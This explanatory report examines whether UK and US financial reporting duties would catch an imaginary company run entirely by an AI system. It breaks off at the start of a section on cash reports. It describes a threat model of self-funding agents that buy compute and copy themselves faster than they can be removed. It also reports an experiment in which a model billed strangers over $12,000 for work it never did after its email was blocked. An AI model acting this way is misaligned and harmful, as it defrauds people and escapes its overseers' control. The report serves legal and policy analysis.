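# Which financial reporting regimes reach lawful AI-controlled accumulation: suspected crime, unusual transactions and security threats compared

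## How financial reporting duties work, and the AI-run company used as a test

Financial reporting duties are laws that require banks and some other businesses to tell the state about certain customer activity. Nearly every country has them. Governments first wrote these laws to target drug money, then extended them to the proceeds of other crimes and, after 2001, to the funding of terrorism. A business with this duty is called a *reporting entity*. Besides banks, most countries include crypto exchanges, accountants, notaries and estate agents. The condition that requires a reporting entity to file a report is the *trigger*. Reports go to a *financial intelligence unit* (FIU), a state body that analyses them and passes some on to the police, a security service or another authority. Passing them on is usually called *disclosure*.

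Countries differ in what triggers a financial report. Banks in the United Kingdom report when they suspect crime, and the same is mostly true in the United States. Dutch law uses indicators to identify "unusual" transactions that must be reported. Canada uses both suspicion and fixed amounts as triggers, and its financial intelligence unit (FIU) may then pass on information relevant to national security threats. Legislators designed all four systems with human offenders in mind, and a company in which an AI system makes every decision fits them awkwardly. Such a company may accumulate money and computing power with no human in effective control. A government might well want to know about this, but the bank may have no crime to suspect.

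### The reporting chain

Suppose a company instructs its bank to send 250,000 to a data-centre operator abroad. Several decisions, each with its own legal test, determine whether any official learns of the payment.

The first duty applies when the company opens its account, before it makes any payment. The bank must establish who the customer is, who owns and controls it, and what business it does. The *OT/VT-narratief* describes how this works in the Netherlands. This 2024 paper from the Financial Expertise Centre (FEC), a partnership of Dutch supervisory and law-enforcement bodies, names customer due diligence and the reporting of transactions as the two main duties of a reporting entity. Reporting depends heavily on due diligence. A large payment for computing power would be strange for a bakery but routine for a software firm, and the bank can tell the difference only from what it knows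 about the customer.

A reporting duty also needs a trigger. For some duties, the law sets a type of transaction and an amount, and the bank must file a *threshold report* whatever it thinks of the customer. A transfer of 250,000 abroad may require a threshold report in one country but not in another. Other triggers depend on the bank's judgement. For a report based on suspicion, the amount alone is rarely enough, and something about the customer or the payment has to suggest crime.

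The FIU applies its own test to the reports it receives. In the Netherlands a bank may call a transaction unusual, but only the FIU may declare it suspicious, and until then the report is a state secret that nobody outside the FIU can see. Its analysts can ask the reporting entity further questions, request tax data, draw on police information and exchange information with foreign FIUs. They can also compare a report with every other report on file, which no bank can do. The priorities of investigators and prosecutors help determine which reports the analysts examine. The Dutch legislature wanted the FIU to be a buffer between bank and police, because "suspicious" is a police judgement and a bank that used the word would be calling its own client a criminal.

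Once the Dutch FIU has declared the transfer suspicious, investigators and security services can use the information about it. The declaration alone does not make anyone a suspect because it falls short of the suspicion that Article 27 of the Dutch Code of Criminal Procedure requires. Investigators therefore usually combine it with other sources before they bring it into a case. If the information has no use in a criminal case, a supervisor may receive it for administrative enforcement.

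Other countries arrange the steps differently. FEC compared the Dutch system with those of France, Italy, Spain and Belgium, using 2022 figures. In France and Italy, investigators had direct access to threshold reports, whereas the Dutch FIU examines them first. Belgium had no threshold reports. "The authorities had the data" can therefore mean that a detective could search it, or that the data stayed in a secret database until an analyst found a reason to release it.

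### Money laundering and Recommendation 20

Most of these tests concern the proceeds of crime. Money laundering means hiding, moving or converting such proceeds, or in many countries simply possessing them, while knowing or suspecting where they came from. The crime that produced the money, such as a drug sale, fraud or tax evasion, is called the *predicate offence*. Without a predicate offence there are no proceeds to launder, so moving lawfully obtained money by a complicated route is not money laundering, even if it looks odd to the bank.

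Terrorist financing is different because the money can be lawful in origin, such as a salary or a charitable gift, and the offence lies in what the giver intends it for. Reporting duties therefore already cover some lawfully obtained money, but they do so because the money may serve a crime. Who or what controls it matters only as evidence of that crime.

Recommendation 20 of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the international standard in this field, combines both ideas. It requires a financial institution to report promptly to the FIU if it suspects, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that funds are the proceeds of criminal activity or relate to terrorist financing. Facts that should have made the institution suspicious are enough, even if it had no actual suspicion, so a bank cannot avoid the duty by declining to think about a customer. The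 duty covers only suspicions of criminal proceeds or terrorist financing. The size of a payment, its strangeness and the nature of whoever ordered it matter only so far as they point to one of the two.

FATF (2012) adopted the current Recommendations in February 2012 and last amended them in June 2026. They also address the financing of weapons of mass destruction, through sanctions against designated persons and entities (Recommendation 7) rather than the suspicion test of Recommendation 20. FATF's published list of changes up to February 2025 has entries on crypto-assets, non-profit organisations, environmental crime and the ownership of companies, but none on AI systems as customers or controllers of customers.

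Countries may go beyond Recommendation 20. FATF expects them to adapt the measures to their circumstances, and FEC notes that neither FATF nor the European directives prescribe the terms a country must use to frame the duty. That latitude explains how the Netherlands came to require reports of "unusual" transactions. The international minimum does not reach lawful AI-controlled money, so any reach over it has to come from what a country has added: a wider trigger, a threshold report, or a wider power of disclosure.

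### What counts as lawful AI-controlled accumulation

Lawful AI-controlled accumulation is the gathering of money or resources by an AI system outside effective human control, without any offence. *Gathering* means that holdings grow, either because income exceeds spending or because the system turns income into something it can use later, such as computing power. *Outside effective human control* means that in practice no person decides, reviews or corrects what the system does with those holdings, even if someone has the legal power to do so. *Without any offence* means that no offence is involved in the source of the money, its use, or what anyone told the bank to open the account.

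Control is the hardest of these elements to define, and much of the marketing around AI payments blurs it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how the two technologies interact, argues that a crypto wallet does not make an AI agent autonomous, contrary to a common claim. An agent may act on its own perception and learning and still run on a server that an administrator can shut down, and a wallet changes neither fact. The wallet lets the agent pay without a human approving each payment, which the survey calls automation and which conventional banking software can also do. An agent with a wallet is therefore not necessarily uncontrolled. But the power to shut a system down provides little control if the person who holds it never looks at what the system is doing, so effective control requires both the power to intervene and someone who exercises it.

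A finer scale comes from Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, who describe four levels of independence. At Level 1 a human sponsor supplies the accounts and the computing power, and can end the agent by withdrawing them. Level 2 begins when the agent controls its own funds and breaks even, which they write as

E[R] ≥ C_op

where E[R] is expected revenue over some period and C_op the cost of operating over the same period: running the model, paying for tools, renting servers, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts. A Level 2 agent can still lose everything if its host shuts it down. At Level 3 it can start copies of itself elsewhere, and it persists when new copies appear faster than anyone can remove them (λ_spawn > λ_takedown). Level 4 adds the ability to rewrite its own strategies and code as conditions change. Lawful AI-controlled accumulation needs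 nothing beyond Level 2. An agent that earns more than it costs, with nobody directing it, already qualifies.

Some more familiar businesses look similar to an AI-run company on a bank statement. An automated trading program places thousands of orders without human approval, but the firm that owns it sets its limits, watches its positions and decides what to do with the profits. Another company may let AI write its software, answer its customers and draft its budget, while managers choose the goals and can reverse the results. In both cases the money belongs to an organisation that people run.

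AI-enabled fraud differs on the other element, lawfulness, and an experiment from September 2026 shows how easily an AI system told to make money can cross that line. Bottleneck Labs, which runs experiments with AI agents, gave seven models $300 each, an unlocked computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. According to its *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the model Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked them. It then switched to sending invoices, and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. The laboratory voided the invoices at once. Had anyone paid, the money would probably have been the proceeds of fraud, and the ordinary rules on suspected crime would have applied. This is uncertain because fraud requires dishonesty, and the law does not recognise an AI system as an actor that can be dishonest. Qu and colleagues point out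 that liability at present falls on developers, deployers or operators. If none of them knew about the invoices, a prosecutor would have to base the offence on their conduct in deploying the system.

### Why some researchers worry about it

Qu and colleagues are first concerned that an AI system with money to buy its own computing power can keep running after its user loses interest. At higher levels of independence, it can also pay to run copies of itself on other providers' machines. They add that harm becomes harder to trace to a responsible person as the system changes over time, and that an agent that hires people for physical tasks would be directing human labour for its own continuation.

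Lawful activity by an AI-run company can still raise concerns, for two reasons. First, a system that optimises for revenue over a long period may drift into illicit work because it pays better, even if its developer never intended this. Second, the system could exploit the rules without breaking them. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a thought experiment in which someone gives an AI the world's financial information and all its laws, with the goal of "maximum profit legally". The predicted result is a stream of novel exploits, some of them beyond human comprehension. The paper argues that threatening such a system with sanctions would not help, because it would not be breaking the rules that carry them.

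Sceptics reply that agents cannot support themselves, that cloud providers and governments will shut them down, or that a handful of them would not matter. Qu and colleagues concede part of the first objection. They answer the second by arguing that central control affects how common such agents become, not whether they exist, and the third by pointing to early malware, which was also rare. These answers establish that such agents are possible but give little idea of how likely they are or how large the problem might grow. Qu and colleagues nonetheless propose measures close to what financial reporting already does. They would watch for anomalous purchases of resources by automated systems and keep the ability to freeze or seize an agent's funds, which a state can do only if it knows the funds exist.

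### What AI agents earned, held and spent in 2026

AI agents already operate ordinary bank accounts. On 30 November 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by having them run businesses, launched fifteen small companies run by three leading models. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company received $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, card processing through Stripe, web hosting, email, and the means to start further agents. The rules allowed no human help. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which gives results for each company, reports that Santa Picked Up made four sales and lost $177, while Same Day Funeral Programs made two and lost $503. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), counts 12 sales in total, 11 of them by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and revenue of $698. All fifteen companies lost money, and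 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra won the contest because it spent little, although it made no sales.

Bottleneck Labs' seven models did no better, earning nothing in 72 hours at a cost of about $2,800 in model use and $360 in real purchases. Few human founders would show a profit in three days either. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an earlier trial in which one model had a checking account with $250 in it, a virtual card with $100 and a working phone app to promote. After 24 hours it had $250.50 left and no new revenue.

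AI-run businesses have done better with established premises and over longer periods. Fortune (2026) describes shops and cafés that Andon Labs runs with no human decision-makers. A lead agent acts as chief executive, other agents handle purchasing and logistics, and people do the physical work. The agent running a Stockholm café hired two baristas and sold a customer 300 vouchers for free coffee for $952. The café took in over $4,000 in revenue in its first fourteen days, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, but the lease alone required a $13,000 deposit. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that one business under the company's AI system raised its monthly revenue by 127.7 per cent, while another remained 3 per cent below its level at purchase. Simulations cover longer periods. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench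 2*, the leading model, GPT-6 Astra, finished a simulated year of running a vending machine with an average balance of about $15,500.

Figures from the crypto economy look far larger but need more careful reading. x402 is a protocol that lets software pay for data or computing in stablecoins, crypto-assets that keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments on the Base network over 280 days, worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. Some 85 per cent of the payments were circular or ran between wallets in the same linked group. Genuine outside demand was between $0.19 million and $20.3 million, a wide range because nothing on the blockchain marks who controls a payment. The AI label is also unreliable for investment agents. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), which drew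 on more than 1,900 crypto projects tagged as AI, found that most of the agents did not execute trades on their own and that median returns were negative on every platform. One exception is Truth Terminal, cited by Qu and colleagues, a chatbot with its own social-media account and wallet that a BBC headline in 2025 called a crypto millionaire. But most systems of that type depend on issuing novelty coins, and therefore on platforms continuing to let them promote the coins.

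As of 2026, AI systems can hold accounts, pay suppliers, hire staff and sell to the public, but none of these trials shows one amassing millions through ordinary trade. If the Stockholm café kept up its opening pace for a year, it would take in a little over $100,000, less than one per cent of the income of the company described below.

### The test company

The company is imaginary and sized so that its payments involve the main features of all four national systems. An AI system makes all its decisions, and its one human director has truthfully told the bank this. Amounts are in local currency so that the same numbers apply in each country.

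| Flow over one year | Number | Amount each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments received | about 300,000 | about 30 | 9,000,000 |
| Bank transfers received from abroad | 60 | 50,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Transfers sent abroad to rent computing power | 12 | 250,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Card purchase | 1 | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Stablecoin bought from a licensed exchange | – | – | 60,000 |
| Cash in or out | 0 | – | 0 |

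The company takes in 12 million and spends 3,078,000, which leaves 8,922,000 in the bank. It also holds the 60,000 in stablecoin. Tax, which it pays in full, would reduce the bank balance by an amount that varies by country. The company is at Level 2 on the scale of Qu and colleagues because it earns far more than it spends but still depends on a bank and on whoever rents it the machines.

As described, the company breaks no law. Its customers pay for real goods or services that need no special licence. Nobody lied to the bank, so the company did not obtain its account by fraud, and it pays its taxes, so there is no tax offence to serve as a predicate. Renting computing power abroad is an ordinary business expense if the supplier is not under sanctions. None of the four countries has a general offence of letting an AI system run a company, and some lawmakers want to make doing so easier.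 *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* (Cawley, 2026) reports on a state that would let AI set up and operate a whole business with a single human involved, an arrangement very close to that of the test company.

The director is the weakest point in the test case. Company law generally requires directors to exercise judgement and care, and one who leaves everything to a machine may well be failing to do so. In English law, for instance, the consequences of such a failure are civil, between the director and the company, and the failure produces no criminal proceeds. Banks must also identify the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a corporate customer. If they can find none, the international standard lets them record the senior manager, in this case the director. The bank's file can therefore be complete and correct while naming a human as the person in control. The bank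 learns that this is a formality only from the director's own statement.

Two variants change one feature each. In the first, the same business has no bank and runs from a self-held crypto wallet, whose keys the AI system holds. That removes the reporting entity on which most of the chain relies, and leaves the question of which other businesses involved have reporting duties. In the second, the company and its payments are the same, but a foreign state directs it. This variant falls outside the definition because people in that state's government are in control, but it is useful as a comparison. If a regime reacts to the foreign-run company but not to the original, the hostile state triggers it rather than the AI.

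### Three levels of reach

A regime can "catch" the test company at three levels, which differ a good deal in practice. At the lowest level the company is *recorded*, meaning that the FIU holds data on some of its transactions. Threshold reports do this without anyone having formed an opinion, and the data may go unread for years. The company is *reported as a concern* when someone, normally a reporting entity, has flagged it as worrying and given reasons. It is *passed on* when the information has gone to a body that can act, such as the police, a supervisor or a security service.

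The levels usually follow one another, but not always. Where investigators can search threshold reports directly, as in France and Italy, they could find data about the company even if nobody had ever considered it a concern. A bank may flag the company carefully and in detail, only for the FIU to find that it has no legal ground for disclosure. The outcome also depends on who receives the information. A police force has no offence to investigate if a company controlled by an AI system is profitable and pays its taxes, but a security service or financial supervisor has a different mandate and might have reason to act.

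## Suspected crime as the only trigger: the UK Proceeds of Crime Act

A bank in the United Kingdom must report a customer to the FIU only if it suspects money laundering or terrorist financing. UK law does not require reports of transactions above a set size, so a bank need not report a transfer of 250,000 abroad just because it is large. The main duty is in section 330 of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, which makes it a criminal offence not to report. Earlier law covered only drug money. According to the Act's official notes, section 330 widened the duty to the proceeds of any criminal conduct.

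### The elements of section 330

A person commits the offence only if they know or suspect that someone is laundering money, or have reasonable grounds for knowing or suspecting it. As under Recommendation 20, actual suspicion is not necessary. The official notes describe the reasonable-grounds test as one of negligence.

The knowledge or suspicion must be that "another person is engaged in money laundering". A company is a person in English law, so the test company counts as one even though an AI system makes its decisions. An AI system operating without a company is not a person, so a bank or exchange worried about such a system would need to suspect a human or a company behind it.

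The information must also have reached the employee in the course of business in the regulated sector, which Schedule 9 to the Act defines to include banks, crypto exchanges, accountants and many lawyers. The test company deals with at least a bank and an exchange. Schedule 9 does not cover renting out computers, so the data-centre operators the company pays 3 million a year have no duty under section 330, although anyone may file a SAR voluntarily.

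The last condition is that the employee can identify the suspected launderer or locate the property, or has information that may help to do so. A bank that knows its customer will nearly always meet this condition. The employee must then report as soon as practicable, usually to a colleague called the nominated officer. That officer decides whether to send a SAR to the FIU, which is part of the National Crime Agency (NCA). Failure to report carries up to five years in prison. The exceptions include having a reasonable excuse, legal privilege, and not having received the required training, if the employee had no actual suspicion.

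### Criminal conduct and criminal property

Section 330 depends on the definition of money laundering in section 340 of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*. Laundering means committing, attempting or helping to commit one of three offences, all of which require criminal property. Section 327 covers concealing, converting or transferring criminal property, or removing it from the country. Section 328 covers arrangements that help someone else to acquire, keep, use or control criminal property, and section 329 covers acquiring, using or possessing it.

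Property is criminal under section 340 if it is, or represents, a benefit from criminal conduct and the alleged offender knows or suspects this. *Criminal conduct* is anything that is an offence in some part of the UK, or would be if it happened there. Income from abroad can therefore be criminal property even if the business that produced it was legal there, although the Act makes some exceptions for laundering abroad that is lawful where it occurs.

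The first condition is broad. It makes no difference who committed the offence, who benefited or when, and a benefit includes property obtained only partly in connection with the offence. *Money laundering* (Ormerod and Laird, 2021) describes a security company that filed no VAT or tax returns while turning over more than £1 million a year. The Court of Appeal held that the entire undeclared turnover was criminal property, not only the unpaid tax. Ormerod and Laird add that if running a business without a licence is a crime, its turnover is criminal property too.

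However, the definition requires the offence to come first. In *R v Gillies* (2011), the Court of Appeal said that holding money in order to commit a crime with it does not make it criminal property. The National Crime Agency's *Understanding DAMLs and DATFs* (2025) gives the example of a bank customer who is about to send savings to a fraudster. The savings are lawful until they reach the fraudster's account. Much of the worry about AI-controlled wealth is about what the system might do with the money later, which the definition does not cover.

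The second condition, knowledge or suspicion, is hard to apply when an AI system makes the decisions. English law normally treats the state of mind of a company's human officers as the company's own. If the AI system accepted stolen money and the director neither knew nor suspected it, it would be hard to say that the company did. A bank that became suspicious and kept handling the money would still meet the second condition itself.

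### How little suspicion is enough

Parliament did not define suspicion. The usual definition comes from the Court of Appeal's decision in *R v Da Silva* (2006). In that case, the manager of coffee bars at King's Cross station in London had claimed wages for staff who were not working, and the money went into his wife's bank accounts. A jury convicted her of helping him keep the proceeds, after the trial judge told them that "any inkling or fleeting thought" that the money might come from crime would be enough.

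The Court of Appeal thought those words liable to mislead, but upheld the conviction. It ruled that suspecting something means thinking there is a "more than fanciful" possibility that it is true. Vague unease is not enough, but the suspicion need not be clear, firmly grounded or even reasonable. The court also accepted that someone who has a suspicion but honestly dismisses it after further thought might not count as suspecting.

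*Da Silva* concerned a defendant tried under a 1988 Act that the Proceeds of Crime Act has since replaced. It matters for reporting because section 330 also uses the word "suspects", as the judges pointed out. The case summary *Da Silva, Regina v* lists two later judgments that cited it, *K Ltd v National Westminster Bank* and *Shah v HSBC*, in which customers sued banks over payments delayed by reports of suspected crime. The FIU quotes the test in its current guidance, the National Crime Agency's *Submitting a SAR* (2025), but leaves the decision to the reporting entity.

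The standard of suspicion is low, but what the bank suspects must still be money laundering. An employee has a duty to report if they think there is a real possibility that the test company is laundering the proceeds of fraud. Being certain that an AI system controls the company, and alarmed by it, does not create that duty unless the employee also suspects laundering.

### What a prosecutor must prove and what a bank must suspect

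Two judgments from 2008 dealt with how precisely the crime behind the money must be identified at trial. In *R v NW*, decided that January, the prosecution relied mainly on a defendant's lack of visible means of support. The Court of Appeal held that prosecutors had to prove at least the type of crime that had produced the money. It did not think Parliament could have intended to allow a conviction without any particulars of the underlying conduct.

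A few months later, the Court of Appeal took a different approach in *R v Anwoir* (2008). The defendants had links to a London currency exchange with a turnover of about £70,000 a year. In the two and a half years after a change of ownership, it handled £50 million, with no records for £15 million of that and many false invoices. The judges said that prosecutors could prove criminal origin by showing the kind of crime involved, or by showing that the handling of the money led to an "irresistible inference" that it could only have come from crime.

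*Anwoir* prevailed, as the House of Lords refused to hear a further appeal and the Court of Appeal treated the law as settled in *Gillies*. Ryan Gillies, an unemployed 21-year-old, had handed over a carrier bag containing €200,050 in a car park. The jury was entitled to conclude that the cash came from crime, even though nobody could say which crime.

Even under *Anwoir*, wealth without an obvious source does not prove laundering. The judges distinguished *NW*, where the evidence was a lack of visible means, from cases where the way someone held or moved the money needed explaining. They also discussed *Green*, a 2005 civil case on recovering property, in which the judge had held that a claim could not be based solely on the lack of an identifiable lawful income.

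A bank deciding whether to report does not have to meet any of these standards of proof. It need not identify a type of crime or draw an irresistible inference. Ormerod and Laird note that a laundering conviction requires property that really is criminal, whereas the section 330 offence of failing to report does not. They cite a Scottish case, *Ahmad v HM Advocate* (2009), in which the court held that a person could commit that offence even if the suspicion turned out to be mistaken.

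Prosecutors were slower to accept this. The Law Society's *Prosecution of 'failure to disclose' offences* reports that Lord Goldsmith said, while Parliament was considering the Act, that the offence would be used only where laundering had been planned or undertaken. The Crown Prosecution Service changed its guidance in June 2021. *Will the CPS' decision to update its guidance mean an increase* (2021), a commentary by the law firm Kingsley Napley, quotes the new position that a charge is possible even without enough evidence that laundering was planned or took place. Prosecutions had been rare until then, but the change gave bank staff another reason to report when in doubt.

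### Asking for consent

A bank that suspects a customer's money comes from crime also risks laundering it if it carries out the customer's next instruction. The bank can protect itself by asking the FIU for consent, which the FIU now calls a *defence against money laundering*.

Suppose the bank suspects that the 250,000 the test company wants to send abroad came from fraud. It files a SAR that sets out the suspicion, the property and the exact payment it wants a defence for. It must then wait up to seven working days, starting on the next working day. If the FIU agrees, or does not reply in that time, the bank can make the payment without committing a laundering offence. If the FIU refuses, investigators have a further 31 calendar days to try to freeze or seize the money. A judge can extend this period by up to 186 days, according to the Law Commission's *Anti-money laundering* (2019). Throughout,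 the bank must be careful about what it tells the customer, because tipping off the subject of a report can be a crime.

Even without a court order, a payment might be held up for nearly six weeks, which could seriously disrupt an AI system that depends on rented computing power. But the FIU will not consider a request unless the bank suspects that the property is already criminal. The National Crime Agency also rejects requests to take on a customer, requests for advice on what to do, and requests meant to make up for incomplete due diligence. A bank that is uneasy about an AI-run company but suspects no crime therefore cannot use the procedure to pass the decision to the state.

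Some transactions do not need consent. Banks and payment firms can carry out transactions on an account if the criminal property involved is worth less than £3,000. If only part of a balance is suspect, a business in the regulated sector can set that part aside and let the customer use the rest. If the bank suspected all 60 of the test company's transfers from abroad, 3 million in total, but none of its other income, it could hold back 3 million at the end of the year and leave the company with 5,922,000 before tax. The bank would still have to file a SAR under either exemption.

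### Terrorist property

The Terrorism Act 2000 imposes a similar reporting duty for terrorist financing. The National Crime Agency tells a bank that suspects both laundering and terrorist financing to file two separate reports. Consent works in much the same way, except that none of the laundering exemptions applies. A refusal also does not expire after 31 days, so the bank has no defence unless the FIU later agrees.

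The definitions of the property differ more. Terrorist property includes the proceeds of terrorism, but also any money "likely to be used for the purposes of terrorism". This part of UK law therefore covers money because of its likely use, whatever its origin, whereas the Proceeds of Crime Act does not.

A law on AI-controlled wealth could use the same structure, with a duty that depends on likely use or control instead of criminal origin. But the present duty would not cover the test company, because nothing about its sales or computing bills suggests terrorism, and not knowing what an AI system will do with its money is different from thinking that terrorism is likely.

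### Does "no offence" mean "no report"?

There is a simple argument that section 330 does not reach the test company:

1. Criminal property has to be a benefit from an offence.
2. The company's money does not come from any offence, so none of it is criminal property.
3. Without criminal property, nobody who holds or moves the money is laundering it.
4. Section 330 requires reports only about laundering, so the bank has no duty to report.

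The first three steps are sound, but the fourth leaves out suspicion. The bank's duty depends on what it knows, suspects or ought to suspect, and it cannot tell from a bank statement that no offence has occurred. The conclusion holds only if the bank neither suspects an offence nor has reasonable grounds to suspect one.

That is probably true in the test case once the bank has made enquiries. Some 300,000 card payments of about 30 look like retail sales. The sixty transfers of exactly 50,000 from abroad are less ordinary, and the bank might well ask for contracts or invoices, which an honest company could provide. The payments for computing power would match the suppliers' bills. Front companies often have a director who makes no decisions, but here the bank already has a truthful explanation. The bank would still know that an AI system runs a profitable business, which may cause unease but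 by itself gives no reason to think a crime has taken place.

However, wealth that is hard to explain can itself make a bank suspect crime. The company keeps nearly three quarters of its income as pre-tax profit, which would be extraordinary for most retailers. If its AI system has found a way of making money that neither the director nor the bank understands, a bank employee may think fraud is a real possibility. Under *Da Silva*, that is enough for suspicion, even if it is unreasonable. The employee does not have to identify a specific fraud, and the suspicion still counts if it turns out that there was none.

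Banks also report more than the law requires. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, found that about 15 per cent of requests for consent did not meet the suspicion test (reported in Regulation Tomorrow, *The Law Commission final report on the UK SARs regime*, 2019). The figure predates the current guidance and does not cover ordinary SARs, but it suggests that a cautious bank might report the test company anyway.

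The objection therefore shows that a lawful company can be the subject of a required report. It does much less to show that the UK regime reaches lawful AI-controlled accumulation as such. Under UK law, a strange pattern of payments matters only as evidence of crime, whereas US rules also cover some unexplained activity in its own right. The bank would have to describe the suspected criminal property in its SAR and explain its suspicion. An investigator would then look for fraud and, in this case, find none. The bank might never file a report, since it may question the customer first, and a good answer can remove the suspicion. A company that is open about its AI system and keeps good records is therefore less likely to be reported than a secretive one, even if both are equally far outside human control.

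A better reason to expect some AI-run companies to come within section 330 is that "criminal conduct" includes even minor crimes. The UK government agreed to keep this "all-crimes" approach in its *Response to Law Commission review of the SARs regime* (2024). An AI system that sells to hundreds of thousands of customers could easily enter a line of business that requires a licence, and if trading without one is a crime, the income could be criminal property. A bank that suspected this, and suspected that someone at the company knew it, would have to report. The test company avoids this problem because it commits no offence, but a real business of its size might find that hard to achieve.

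If the bank remains worried but does not suspect laundering or terrorist financing, a SAR is the wrong form. The National Crime Agency says SARs are solely for those two subjects, and lists other places to report matters such as tax fraud, sanctions breaches and concerns about charities. It has no entry for a lawful company outside human control, though the list is not exhaustive.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

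Recent changes have not altered the trigger. The amount below which a bank can operate an account without asking for consent rose from £1,000 to £3,000 on 31 July 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Proceeds of Crime (Money Laundering) (Threshold Amount) (Amendment) Order 2025* (2025). The FIU then rewrote its guidance, which still uses the *Da Silva* test. In December, the SRA, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, told firms to discard all earlier versions (*Important updates to SARs guidance*, 2025).

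An amendment to section 330 took effect on 2 February 2026. Banks can now receive official notices that require them to help check whether customers are eligible for state benefits. A bank no longer commits an offence by failing to report if it would have no suspicion, or grounds for one, without information it obtained only by complying with such a notice. This slightly narrows the duty to report and does not affect the test company.

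The Law Commission discussed *thematic reporting*, in which businesses report whatever meets set criteria, whether or not they suspect a crime, and recommended further research into it. In its 2024 response, the UK government said it had consulted on a power to order such reports for particular places or tactics, but had decided against it as disproportionate. Such an order could in principle have required reports on a type of company, including one run by an AI system.

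## Suspected crime plus unexplained activity: the US Bank Secrecy Act

A US bank must report suspected crime, as a UK bank must, but it may also have to report a payment simply because the bank cannot explain it. The duty comes from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, since amended several times. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, is the country's FIU and also writes the detailed reporting rules, which have separate versions for different types of business. The version for banks, eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, is section 1020.320 of title 31 of the federal regulations.

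### Minimum amount, illegal funds and evasion

The bank rule applies to transactions of at least $5,000 carried out or attempted through the bank. Related transactions count together toward that minimum. FinCEN added the minimum when it issued the rule, after many banks and trade associations asked for one, according to its *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations; Requirement To Report Suspicious Transactions* (1996). The test company's bank transfers are all far above $5,000.

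A bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more only if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the transaction involves illegal funds, evasion or unexplained activity. FinCEN included "reason to suspect" to add an element of due diligence, much as UK law does with "reasonable grounds".

The illegal-funds limb covers money that comes from illegal activity, and transactions meant to disguise such money as part of a plan to break federal law or avoid a federal reporting requirement. FinCEN said in 1996 that only violations of federal law count, though a breach of state law can often serve as the basis for a federal offence. The UK definition of criminal conduct is broader because it includes any offence in any part of the country. The US rule covers disguising the *control* of funds only if the funds come from illegal activity, so it does not apply merely because an AI system operates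 behind a human director. The test company has also told the bank who makes its decisions, so it is not disguising control.

The evasion limb covers transactions designed to get around the Act's requirements. The standard example is structuring, or arranging cash transactions to avoid a cash report. Structuring is unlawful even if the customer earned the cash honestly, so this limb can apply to lawfully earned money. The test company uses no cash and answers its bank's questions truthfully, so the bank has no evasion to report.

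A bank has 30 days to file a SAR after it detects the relevant facts, or up to 60 if it cannot yet identify a suspect. The rule has no equivalent of the UK consent procedure. Under FinCEN's 1996 notice, banks could decide whether to keep a customer they had reported, unless an authorised official instructed them in writing. A report on the test company would therefore not automatically delay its payments for computing power.

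### Activity the bank cannot explain

The third limb covers a transaction that has "no business or apparent lawful purpose", or that is out of character for the customer. The bank must report either kind only if it knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the available facts, including the transaction's background and possible purpose.

The third limb does not name a crime, so a US bank can meet it without any theory about what offence took place. UK law sets a low standard of suspicion, but the bank must still suspect money laundering or terrorist financing. The US rule is therefore wider on its face.

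Some banks and trade associations objected when FinCEN proposed the limb in 1995, because banks would have to report transactions that nobody could definitively link to wrongdoing. FinCEN kept it because launderers use steps that look lawful, such as opening accounts and wiring money, and may spread them across several banks so that none sees the whole pattern. FinCEN removed a reference to what a customer's class would normally do, because commenters feared that banks would have to compare groups of customers by their personal characteristics. Under the final rule, the bank therefore compares a transaction with what it would expect of the test company in particular, and a difference from companies with human managers is not enough to meet the limb.

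The limb is also more closely tied to crime than it first appears. The rule begins by requiring reports of suspicious transactions "relevant to a possible violation of law or regulation", and the part of the Act that authorises SARs uses the same phrase. This could mean that an unexplained transaction automatically counts as relevant to a possible violation, or that the bank must also see some possibility of a violation. The first reading fits the text better, because the rule requires a report if a transaction meets one of the limbs, and adds no further test. But FinCEN included such transactions because it thought they should raise suspicions of illegality.

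The test company can explain its payments. The public pays it by card, larger customers abroad pay it by bank transfer, and it rents computing power to run its software business. As in the UK, the bank might ask for invoices for the transfers from abroad. It might also ask why the company wants stablecoin. If truthful answers match the records, the bank has a reasonable explanation and no duty to report under this limb. Renting servers has the same business purpose whether a person or an AI system orders them.

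The growing bank balance does not change this, because FinCEN's definition of a transaction covers purchases, deposits, withdrawals, transfers and similar dealings, but not simply holding money. The bank must look for an explanation of the payments that produced the $8.9 million, not of the company's decision to keep it.

The explanation could fail if the company's behaviour stopped matching its business, for example if it tripled its spending on computing power with no new product or rise in sales, or if it began buying laboratory equipment. FinCEN's 1996 notice lists payments out of proportion to a customer's stated business as an example of activity that calls for closer judgement. A new line of business could still explain the purchases, but the bank would have to learn of it.

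The case is harder if the director can say only that the AI system ordered a payment and gave no reason. The bank would then know who made the decision but not what the payment is for. If the invoice and the company's records did not suggest a plausible purpose either, the bank would probably have to report the payment, even if nobody had broken the law. This is the clearest way the US rule could reach lawful AI-controlled accumulation. But it depends on the payment being hard to understand, and a system could gather a great deal of money and computing power through payments that all make obvious commercial sense.

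The exchange that sells the stablecoin has a similar duty if it is a money services business, a US category that includes firms that transmit money for others. The rule for these businesses, also in the eCFR, covers transactions with no business or apparent lawful purpose, but has no separate test for transactions out of character for the customer.

### The cash report

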